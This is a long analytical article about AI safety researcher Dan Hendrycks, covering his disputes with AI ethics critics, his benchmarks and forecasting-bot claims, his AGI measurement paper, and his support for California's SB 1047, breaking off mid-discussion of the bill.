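# Dan Hendrycks on X: His Recurring Arguments and Public Disputes

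## Who Hendrycks is, and his 2023 dispute with AI ethics critics

Dan Hendrycks is an American machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that he and Oliver Zhang founded in 2022. CAIS does technical research, lends computing power to other safety researchers, and tries to persuade governments and the public that advanced AI could cause catastrophes, including human extinction. Hendrycks makes the same case on X, where he also comments on new models and argues with researchers, investors and AI companies.

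His reputation among engineers is older than any of this. In 2016, while still an undergraduate at the University of Chicago, he and Kevin Gimpel proposed the Gaussian Error Linear Unit, or GELU. It is an activation function, the small formula that an artificial neuron applies to its input before passing a number on. The standard choice at the time, ReLU, lets positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. GELU makes that cutoff smooth by multiplying the input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below x:

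GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

GELU leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged, shrinks large negative ones to almost nothing, and partly shrinks those near zero. MATS describes it in its biography *Dan Hendrycks* as the most-used activation in leading models such as BERT and GPT. That was truer a few years ago, and Meta's Llama models, for instance, use a different function. Still, few graduate students have developed a formula used in so many systems.

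He is better known for benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he led the work on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test from 2020 that covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. MATH followed in 2021, with 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions. For several years, the AI companies whose products he was warning about routinely quoted MMLU scores when they released a model.

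In July 2023, VentureBeat reported that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) received over 90% of its funding through Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, are prominent in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. Many effective altruists consider an AI catastrophe the most pressing problem. CAIS has since moved closer to national security work. In 2026, it appointed Devin Kim, an early xAI employee, as president and set up a Frontier Security Institute.

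Hendrycks has also advised the companies he worries about. He became safety adviser to Elon Musk's xAI in July 2023, according to a CAIS listing of a news story by Peters and Roth (2023), *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI*. TIME reported that the CAIS newsletter had warned that a new Musk company would intensify competition and leave developers less time for safety. Hendrycks then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask how the company planned to approach safety, and this led to his recruitment. He told TIME that the warning still stood. He took a salary of $1 a year and no equity, to avoid conflicts of interest. SCAI's *Dan HENDRYCKS* (2025), a contributor's biography from April 2025, lists him in the role on the same terms.

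In November 2024 he also became an advisor to Scale AI, which labels data for companies that train models, according to his LinkedIn profile, as reported in Goldman (2024), *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*. He later advised Meta too. Although his advisory pay was token, opponents of SB 1047, the California AI safety bill of 2024, accused him of a conflict of interest over his stake in the security company Gray Swan. His advisory work ended only hours before a panel on 18 November 2026, according to the moderator in Constantin (2026), *DealBook AGI panel*.

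Hendrycks posted on X for years as @DanHendrycks, and by mid-2026 was posting as @hendrycks. When the news site Digg sorted 200 of his posts by topic in July 2026, AI capabilities and benchmarks were the most common topic. The count was done by software, so it is only a rough guide, and it doesn't show which posts started disputes. His opponents include people who want developers to publish a model's learned parameters so that anyone can run or alter it (open weights), and supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), who think companies should build AI as fast as possible. Many of his posts survive only as quotations in news stories, newsletters or blogs, so their wording is only as reliable as the page quoting them, and the replies are often lost.

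His first large public dispute set him against people who, like him, wanted governments to regulate AI.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signers proposed no policy and gave no date or probability. CAIS kept the statement short deliberately, explaining in the preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took them seriously. Common knowledge here means that each worried expert can see that the others are worried too.

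By that measure the statement worked. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed at release, and TIME put the number above 500 that September. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Bill Gates, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Marian Rogers Croak, the vice president over Google's centre for responsible AI, also signed, which is a reason to be cautious about sharply separating an "ethics" camp from a "safety" camp. The Center for AI Safety pointedly noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed.

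Hendrycks told The New York Times that the statement was a "coming out" for some industry leaders, a remark Popular Science repeated in *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*. He thought even AI researchers wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

### What the ethics researchers objected to

Critics had raised the objection before the statement appeared. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, had published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, nicknamed "Stochastic Parrots". Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote that paper, responded through Gebru's research organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They agreed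 with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media. But Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their complaint that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations and steered discussion toward imagined "powerful digital minds".

DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argues that because the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", regulation should instead aim at transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. In Reuters's *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

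They also objected to the philosophy behind the letter. A passage preserved in *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023) describes the Future of Life Institute as longtermist, meaning it gives great weight to the far future, and as broadly sympathetic to a vision of enhanced posthumans who colonise space and "create trillions of digital people".

All of this was about somebody else's letter, but DAIR recirculated the statement on the day CAIS published its sentence, and one of DAIR's engineers, Dylan Baker, attacked the new text directly. Baker told Popular Science that it was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and that it distracted from algorithmic harm, exploited labour, stolen data and the resources that AI consumes.

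Other critics developed the argument over the following weeks. Lajoie and Sridhar, both of the Montreal AI institute Mila, wrote in Noema magazine with Blake Richards and Blaise Agüera y Arcas that a focus on extinction could distract from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. An essay in Undark argued that the signers had an incentive to warn of a hypothetical threat because doing so is cheaper than repairing products already on sale.

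These texts mix two complaints that may need separate replies. The complaint about attention is that officials, journalists and funders have limited time, and that talk of extinction will use it up. The complaint about influence is that the people who profit from AI get to define its dangers, and that they naturally prefer dangers that lie in the future and in the technology itself to ones that lie in their own conduct.

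### "Yes/and"

Hendrycks replied the day the statement was published, in a thread quoted in part by a CNN wire story on WRAL TechWire. He credited the idea of the statement to David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, and said that signing it did not stop anyone from dealing with algorithmic bias or misinformation. He also listed cyberattacks among the important and urgent risks. "Societies can manage multiple risks at once; it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and,'" he wrote. He added that it would be reckless "to exclusively prioritize present harms" and reckless "to ignore them as well".

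The last sentence is a bit tangled, but "them" can only mean the present harms. That reading favors Hendrycks, because it means he was granting that the critics' subject mattered. The press release supports it by listing malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks. The charge that he told people to forget about present harms is therefore wrong.

This only partly answers the complaint about attention. A government can fight discrimination by algorithms and prepare for dangerous future systems in the same year, but calling something a priority ranks it against other problems. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, a philosopher and two computer scientists, questioned that ranking in the most careful of the replies, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. They allowed that the advances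 of 2023 had perhaps made it more probable that some future system would go rogue, but they doubted that extinction from AI belonged yet among the "global priorities," which they thought should mean the most important and urgent problems humanity faces. In his surviving posts, Hendrycks gives no rule for choosing between the two kinds of risk when legislators have time for only one bill.

Hendrycks does rank AI risks. He told TIME a few months later that an international arms race in military AI would have an 80% chance of ending in a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity. Anyone who believes that should, and nearly always will, put the arms race ahead of biased hiring software. "Yes/and" fairly describes how a society could address both, but it is a less useful guide to how Hendrycks himself would spend money or a senator's time.

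The Hendrycks posts that CNN quoted don't address the complaint about influence. The charge of self-serving hype is weak when applied to all the signers, since Hinton had just left Google to speak freely and McKibben had no AI model to sell. Even the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who called the warnings "a form of bluffing", told Popular Science that most of the signers meant well. But a chief executive can sincerely fear extinction and still benefit when discussion shifts from existing training data to future superintelligence. To answer that complaint, Hendrycks would have had to discuss who gets a hearing from regulators, and on what terms.

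There was also a more basic disagreement about whether existential risk from AI is real. Meredith Whittaker, another prominent AI ethicist, called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" (quoted in Häggström, 2024, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*). Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who mostly sympathizes with the safety side, considers this disagreement the core issue, and he seems right. Hendrycks's "yes/and" reply works only for readers who already accept that there is something to worry about. Any attention to an imaginary danger is wasted, even if plenty remains for other problems, but asking people to stop mentioning a real one is a bad idea even when mentioning it does some harm.

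### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

The complaint about attention is at least partly an empirical claim, and researchers have since tested it. Häggström explains why the answer isn't obvious in advance. If the total attention people give to AI's effects on society is fixed, attention to extinction reduces attention to bias. But alarming news may increase the total, and enough of the increase could go to the study of bias to leave it better off than before.

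Häggström reviews two early attempts to find out. Erich Grunewald looked at various proxies for attention and resources going to AI ethics in 2023 and found a substantial net increase after the two open letters. This is only suggestive, because GPT-4 came out in the same months and probably raised interest in AI in general. A Friedrich study from the same year avoided that problem with an experiment, in which people who first read about AI safety concerns showed greater support for work on ethics problems.

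The best evidence came in April 2025, when *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi, reported three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate social harm, or a benefit, and then answered questions about their worries. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not change concern about immediate harms, which worried participants much more to begin with. Gilardi said in the university's announcement that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'", nearly the same point Hendrycks had posted two years earlier.

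That result favors Hendrycks, but on a narrower question than the one his critics were asking. The experiments measured how members of the public felt shortly after reading headlines. Baker's complaint was also about regulators, and the DAIR authors were writing about what regulation should aim at. It is easier for a voter to worry about two problems than for a committee to draft two laws. Grunewald's proxies come closer to measuring how resources are distributed, but they cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of the technology. The simple version of the distraction claim, that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about bias, now looks false. The version about legislative time and access to power remains mostly untested.

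### Where the critics stood by 2025 and 2026

For a while the sceptics' arguments gained traction, as Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* noted in late 2024. Its author's favourite case for scepticism was in *AI Snake Oil*, a book that Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor had just published. In April 2025 the pair restated their view as a positive thesis, that AI is a "normal" technology comparable to electricity. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes them as saying that this "is not to understate its impact". They reject the habit, which they find among both utopians and doomsayers, of treating AI as something like a separate species. This position is stronger than the one from March 2023 because it does not depend on calling powerful systems imaginary. That claim had become awkward by November 2026, when the Neuralink co-founder Max Hodak said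 on a panel with Hendrycks that current models already count as artificial general intelligence.

Public attention, meanwhile, returned to extinction. On 9 September 2026, an AI researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic over the risk. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge of interest in the following days, increased further by calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies. CAIS publishes the newsletter, so it is not a neutral source on interest in CAIS's own cause.

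On the same day as Coxon's post, Hendrycks published the essay *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026), in which he attacks utilitarians at AI companies who imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Gebru and her co-authors had objected in 2023 to a similar vision, of trillions of digital people, because they thought it drew attention away from the harm that companies were already doing. Hendrycks fears that people inside the companies will act on such a vision.

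## What he claims from benchmarks: progress, forecasting and timelines

Concern about what AI companies might do with a superhuman system makes most sense if such a system could arrive soon. Hendrycks argues that it could, relying largely on tests, several of which he helped make. He and his collaborators write questions that current models fail, and he posts the scores as newer models improve and compares them with human performance. The scores are usually easy to check, but the comparison with people is harder to defend because a model can match a person on a test without matching that person at much else.

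MATH is the simplest example. When Hendrycks and his co-authors published it in 2021, the best models they tried solved about 7% of the competition problems. Among the few people they tested, a computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. In April 2024 Hendrycks posted that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo was about as good at MATH as he was. Models had gone from 7% to matching the test's lead author in three years, which is very fast. But MATH consists of short problems with known answers, and developers can train a model on thousands of similar ones, so matching Hendrycks on the test does not show that GPT-4 Turbo could do his work as a machine learning researcher.

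MMLU scores also rose, from 44% for GPT-3 in 2020 to above 90% for the leading models by early 2025. At that point a benchmark is saturated, meaning that models score too high for it to distinguish between them.

### Humanity's Last Exam

CAIS and the data company Scale AI built a much harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Hendrycks is senior author of the paper of the same name (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The questions came from nearly a thousand specialists, with a $500,000 prize pool for the best ones. Several leading models attempted each question before human reviewers saw it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse than chance. The finished exam has 2,500 questions. In the early-2025 paper, OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set, at 8.0%.

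That starting score was low partly because the organisers had removed questions that the models of the day could answer. Some of the later rise would therefore have appeared as soon as anyone tested a model that hadn't been used in the filtering, but the rise was much too large for that to be the main explanation. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web before it answers, reached 26.6% within two weeks of the exam's release in January 2025, and Hendrycks posted about the result that February. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. The 8% was scored without tools, so it is not quite comparable with the 74.2%.

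In the paper, Phan and colleagues also thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists the company's own system at 53.0% on 29 December 2025. Zoom has an interest in that result, but the same list has Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.1% and Gemini 3 Deep Think at 53.4% in February 2026, so the forecast was at worst a few weeks off. Phan and colleagues cautioned that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but would not on its own amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or the ability to do research unaided.

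In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes its finding that published research directly conflicted with 29% (± 3.7 points) of the official answers. The official answer to one question, about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, was oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of atoms of this synthetic element, and theorists expect it to be neither a gas nor especially unreactive.

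FutureHouse blamed the way the organisers had rewarded contributors, and a made-up example shows why that is plausible. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer. The models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, so the filter discards those 760 and keeps 190. Hardly any model will give the wrong official answers, so all 50 bad questions get through. Bad questions have risen from 5% of the submissions to 21% of the 240 that remain. Human reviewers then have to catch them, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

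The exam's makers replied in a revision of their paper. Their own experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers across the exam and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25% when they relied on a single expert's judgement, which they considered close to FutureHouse's method. This reasonably explains the gap between 18% and 29%, but the makers still conceded most of the point, because nearly one in five answers in those subjects remained in dispute. One reader of *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* was amused because Hendrycks had complained about mislabelled answers in GPQA, a rival set of expert questions.

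The errors matter more now than they did when models scored 8%. If around 15% of the official answers are wrong, a model that knew everything would score about 85%, and more than half of the questions Fable 5.2 still misses could have wrong official answers. CAIS has kept repairing the exam. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes HLE-Rolling, a corrected version last updated on 17 September 2026, in which harder questions from a held-out set replace some of the easy ones. It is meant for use when models "hit the noise ceiling" of the original. Another version, HLE-Diamond, is a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives it a tenth of the weight in the firm's overall index of models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in the firm's October 2026 tests.

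The audit also revived an older dispute among safety researchers about whether people like Hendrycks should make such tests. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that developers use benchmarks to improve capabilities, so anyone worried about superintelligence should not build them. Another replied that officials need to know how close models are to helping with bioterrorism or automating research. Both commenters more or less agreed that the second argument is stronger for tests of a specific danger than for HLE, and it is. Governments can learn little about what to do from a general exam of hard academic questions, and every laboratory can use it as a target for improving its models.

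### The "superhuman" forecasting bot

Hendrycks's most contested claim about AI progress concerned a much smaller test, of a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks co-wrote, presented the bot on 8 September 2024 in response to the forecaster Nate Silver, who had said that AI would need "15 or 20" years to become superhuman at forecasting. On X, Hendrycks announced an AI that "can predict the future at a superhuman level" (quoted in FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*). The thread had more than half a million views within two days. He also predicted that AI forecasters would soon automate most prediction markets, the sites where people bet on future events.

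The bot was GPT-4o with a long prompt. Given a question, it searched for news and opinion articles, summarised the facts, listed reasons for and against, and weighed them. It then adjusted for the press's bias toward negative and sensational news, estimated a tentative probability, checked whether it was plausible, and gave a final one.

CAIS tested the bot by retrodiction, which means asking a model about past events while hiding the outcome. The team took 177 questions from Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast events, and restricted the bot's searches to articles published before a cutoff date. They believed GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. The Metaculus crowd got 87.0% accuracy and the bot 87.7%, plus or minus 1.4 points, which supports a tie at most. If accuracy here means the share of questions on which a forecaster leaned the right way, the bot's lead is about one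 question in 177.

Within hours, commenters were arguing that the bot could still see information from after the cutoff date. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, tested the announcement's own example, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. *AI forecasting bots incoming* records that he searched Google for an Israeli attack on Iran with the cutoff set to 1 October 2023. The top result was dated August 2022, but its text included updates from 19 April 2024. Habryka later found that the bot's code did look for tags showing when a page had last changed, though he doubted that these were reliable. Another commenter pointed out that even perfect dates would not have been enough. Articles that turned out to be right attract more readers and links afterwards, so a search made today ranks them above those that were wrong. This gives the bot a hint about the outcome even if it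 reads only articles written beforehand.

Then there was the model's own memory. Danny Halawi, the lead author of a longer and more careful study of AI forecasting, noticed that GPT-4o knew that Mike Johnson had replaced Kevin McCarthy as Speaker of the US House of Representatives. That happened in late October 2023, and it was one of the questions on Metaculus. Halawi ran the CAIS code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023, and scored the results with the Brier score. This is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

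Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. On Halawi's questions the crowd averaged 0.141 and the bot 0.195, so the bot's score was roughly halfway between the crowd's and the score for always answering 50%.

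Halawi's rerun was informal, and one commenter found the result so poor that he wanted someone to check the rerun too, which seems fair. But the rerun used fresh questions, which testing the claim required, and the gap was large.

The choice of questions also drew complaints. The four-page technical report hardly explained how CAIS had picked its 177 questions, although Hendrycks had earlier helped to build a set of thousands for this purpose. Small samples can mislead badly in forecasting. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that, in a tournament of 50 questions, a clearly noisier forecaster would beat a perfect one 24% of the time. The problem is smaller with 177 questions, but a one-question lead is still too small to support a conclusion.

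FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, also objected that the bot beat the crowd only after its makers had statistically adjusted its probabilities, and that nobody had adjusted the crowd's. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a later review, gives Brier scores of 0.0952 for the crowd, 0.0934 for the bot with the adjustment, and 0.0999 for the bot without it. FutureSearch disclosed that a simple bot with superhuman skill would make much of the company's work obsolete. It withdrew one criticism after readers showed that it had misread how CAIS averaged its results.

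The dispute was partly about the word "superhuman". CAIS argued in its announcement that crowds of forecasters are mostly superhuman because they beat nearly every individual, so a bot that equals a crowd is superhuman too. It noted that researchers call image classifiers superhuman on a standard set of photographs even though doctored pictures fool them. FutureSearch wanted to reserve the word for a system that consistently beats the crowd on many randomly chosen questions. One reader thought this was unfairly strict, but FutureSearch answered that a few very good individuals already perform at about the crowd's level, so the standard shouldn't be much lower. Another reader suspected that the Metaculus crowd forecast does well partly because it gives recent forecasts more weight, in which case equalling it may mostly mean keeping up with the news.

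CAIS's definition is defensible if readers know about it, and Hendrycks's post did say that he meant "on par with groups of human forecasters working together". People scrolling past would still have understood a stronger claim. The definition also doesn't fix the problem with the data, because either meaning requires the bot to match the crowd on questions whose answers it could not see.

Hendrycks defended the word and answered several critics in the comments on Manifold, a prediction market where users were betting on whether the claim had serious flaws. A co-author insisted that the screening for leaked articles had been stricter than people assumed. The announcement said that the bot did poorly on very recent events and that its probabilities were not always consistent. Users soon found inconsistencies. One asked whether Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before 2030, before 2040 and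 before 2050, and got 35%, 30% and 30%. A later deadline can't make an event less likely, since anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040.

Metaculus invited Hendrycks to enter its contest for bots and offered to pay for the computing. The contest's questions are about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot leak. Entering would have settled the matter much faster than the argument did.

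FutureSearch agreed with the lesser claim in CAIS's announcement, that the AI forecasters of 2024 could already beat average and even experienced people. But it thought any of them were very unlikely to come close to the crowd or to the top 2% of Metaculus users.

Later systems have closed that gap. The 2025 evaluation, which used 464 Metaculus questions, found that the best models seemed to pass the crowd but clearly trailed experts. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put the best AI systems at about 31 points on a Metaculus scale where top professionals had 36, and predicted parity in roughly six months. Parity came sooner, as Wilson (2026) reported a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Their lead had been similarly small that spring,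 but 20 points a year before that.

Silver's estimate of 15 or 20 years was badly wrong, and Hendrycks was right that the change was near. But the recent results don't vindicate the 2024 test, because they came from different and far stronger systems answering questions that were still open. The poor score on Halawi's questions is still the best evidence about FiveThirtyNine itself.

His forecast about prediction markets is harder to judge, since "soon" has no date. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises a good objection to it, though Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells forecasts by people with outstanding records. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the market's price for an event, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A model that mostly copies the market cannot replace it, because it would then have no prices to copy. Good Judgment also cites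 a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it.

### Putting a number on AGI

A tie in forecasting or a high exam score doesn't show how far a model is from general intelligence. In October 2025, *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and many co-authors, proposed a way to measure that distance. The paper defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this specific, it uses Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human test results and which divides intelligence into broad abilities. The paper scores ten of these abilities, each worth up to 10 points, so a full score is 100%.

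| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total is a simple sum, which for GPT-5 is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57.

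Extending the trend in these total scores is a poor way to predict when a model will reach 100%. The score rose 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and GPT-5's in August 2025, and at that pace it would reach 100% in early 2029. But reasoning, mathematics and hearing accounted for 19 of the 30 points, and GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics. Long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience, contributed none. The date depends on when somebody solves that problem, which can't be predicted from the total scores.

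The equal weights have attracted the most criticism. No psychological finding shows that hearing matters exactly as much as reasoning, and the paper uses equal weights for breadth and simplicity. Adding the scores also lets strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate competence in every ability, and replaces the simple average with a family of averages that give low scores more influence. GPT-5 scores about 24% on this measure. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give it zero because one of its scores in the table is zero.

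Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipated some of this, warning that a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired if it could not form lasting memories, much like a person with amnesia. The ten separate scores are therefore more useful than the total, though people naturally repeat the total. The total is also a limited guide to the risks that worry Hendrycks, because it measures how closely a system resembles an educated adult. A model could be very dangerous in cybersecurity or biology even if it processed audio poorly and retained nothing from past conversations.

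The same month, CAIS and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. An agent gets the same brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work at least as readily as the freelancer's. At release, the best agent, Manus, passed on six projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 passed on 1.7%.

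GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI by one of Hendrycks's measures and almost useless as a freelancer by another. Both results can be correct because a paid project usually needs several abilities at once over many hours. A client will reject an animation with a corrupted file even if the agent reasoned well about the plot. The Index could therefore stay low for a long time and then rise quickly once the last weak ability improves, so the October 2025 results are a poor guide to what agents can do a year later.

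## SB 1047, open models, and the quarrels with a16z and Yann LeCun

Testing a model makes it safer only if someone runs the tests before release and acts on the results. In 2024 Hendrycks backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have legally required developers of the most expensive models to do both. His opponents argued about his motives nearly as much as about the bill.

### What the bill required

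Scott Wiener, the state senator for San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 and amended it repeatedly before it passed in August. The version in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. No existing model was known to have passed both thresholds.

The developer of such a model had to write a safety plan before training, publish it with redactions, and be able to shut the model down. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, this meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage through biological, nuclear or similar weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or unsupervised acts by the model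 that would be crimes if a person committed them. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

CAIS had a large part in writing SB 1047, though people disagree about how large. Wiener published an outline of the bill in 2023 and approached CAIS for help. CAIS then set up a lobbying arm, which co-sponsored the bill with Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit. Nathan Calvin, the lobbying arm's senior policy counsel, said on a podcast that it "provided technical advising" and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Pirate Wires (2024), a technology news site that was hostile to the bill, replied that the lobbying arm had written it "in all but name". Both accounts could be true, since sponsors of California bills often draft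 much of the text and let the legislator decide what goes in.

### The campaign on X

Soon after Wiener introduced the bill, Hendrycks posted a detailed thread defending its provisions. Many of his later posts were about who supported it. In May 2024 he publicised endorsements from Hinton and Bengio. In August, while Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), was listing the bill's opponents on X, Hendrycks posted that a co-founder of the software company Notion supported it. On 29 August he posted that the legislature had passed the bill.

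Endorsements are a weak argument for a law, but these countered one objection to the bill. Investors had said that it showed "a fundamental misunderstanding of the technology", a claim that was hard to maintain when Bengio and Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported it. In a letter that August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "an important and reasonable first step". The Notion endorsement showed that technology founders were divided. Neither endorsement showed what the bill's text would do to a startup, and no documented exchange shows Hendrycks and Casado debating that question.

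Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, didn't engage with the bill's text either. He responded to a list of supporters with ties to effective altruism by posting "EA just doing EA things", Fortune (2024) reported. Elon Musk did more for Hendrycks's side in late August, when he called the bill "a tough call" but said California should probably pass it.

### What a16z argued

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the fullest case against the bill in a letter to Wiener dated 2 August 2024, which set out seven complaints and some constitutional objections. The firm said it had holdings in nearly 100 AI companies, which gave it a financial stake in the bill but also knowledge of the industry.

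Its main complaint was that the bill would burden startups. The firm wrote that even early-stage AI startups "routinely exceed" $100 million in training costs, citing several that had raised more than that from investors, but a startup can raise $100 million without spending it all on computing for one model. The firm also counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, the bill's threshold for fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model. But those three had passed that number in their original training, and the threshold applied to computing spent on fine-tuning a model the bill already covered.

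The firm then predicted that Moore's Law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would soon bring many startups under the bill. But cheaper computing would have removed models from the bill's coverage, because a model trained with 10^26 operations would no longer have been covered once that much computing cost less than $100 million. The leading companies were spending more each year, but a company that can spend $100 million on a single training run can afford to write a safety plan.

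The letter was right that the bill, as written at the time, set no minimum cost in its fine-tuning rule and required company officers to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury. But perjury requires a willful falsehood, so the popular claim that founders could go to jail over honest mistakes was wrong. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, recalls that the Brookings Institution called this claim a misrepresentation of the bill. Still, asking someone to swear to the size of a speculative risk is a strange use of perjury law, and lawyers would have told their clients to list every danger they could imagine.

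Wiener amended the bill on 15 August, partly along lines that Anthropic had suggested. He removed the perjury clause and replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law. Fine-tuning now counted only if it cost at least $10 million. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, wrote in his *Guide to SB 1047* that, apart from some whistleblower protections and rules for very large computing clusters, it did not affect anyone below the bill's two spending limits.

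Wiener also dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator. The newsletter From the New World objected that CAIS was advertising an "elimination" when the division had merely become the Board of Frontier Models. The objection had some merit because a board did remain, though incident reports went to the Attorney General.

In its letter, the firm argued that the bill threatened American leadership because Chinese companies were catching up and developers would leave California. It did not estimate how much tests and a written plan would slow developers, and leading developers were already doing much of this voluntarily. Lovely (2024) pointed out in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that leaving would not have helped a company that still wanted Californian customers. The firm complained both that the bill covered developers with no connection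 to California and that developers could escape it by moving. These complaints are consistent only if courts would have narrowed the bill's reach.

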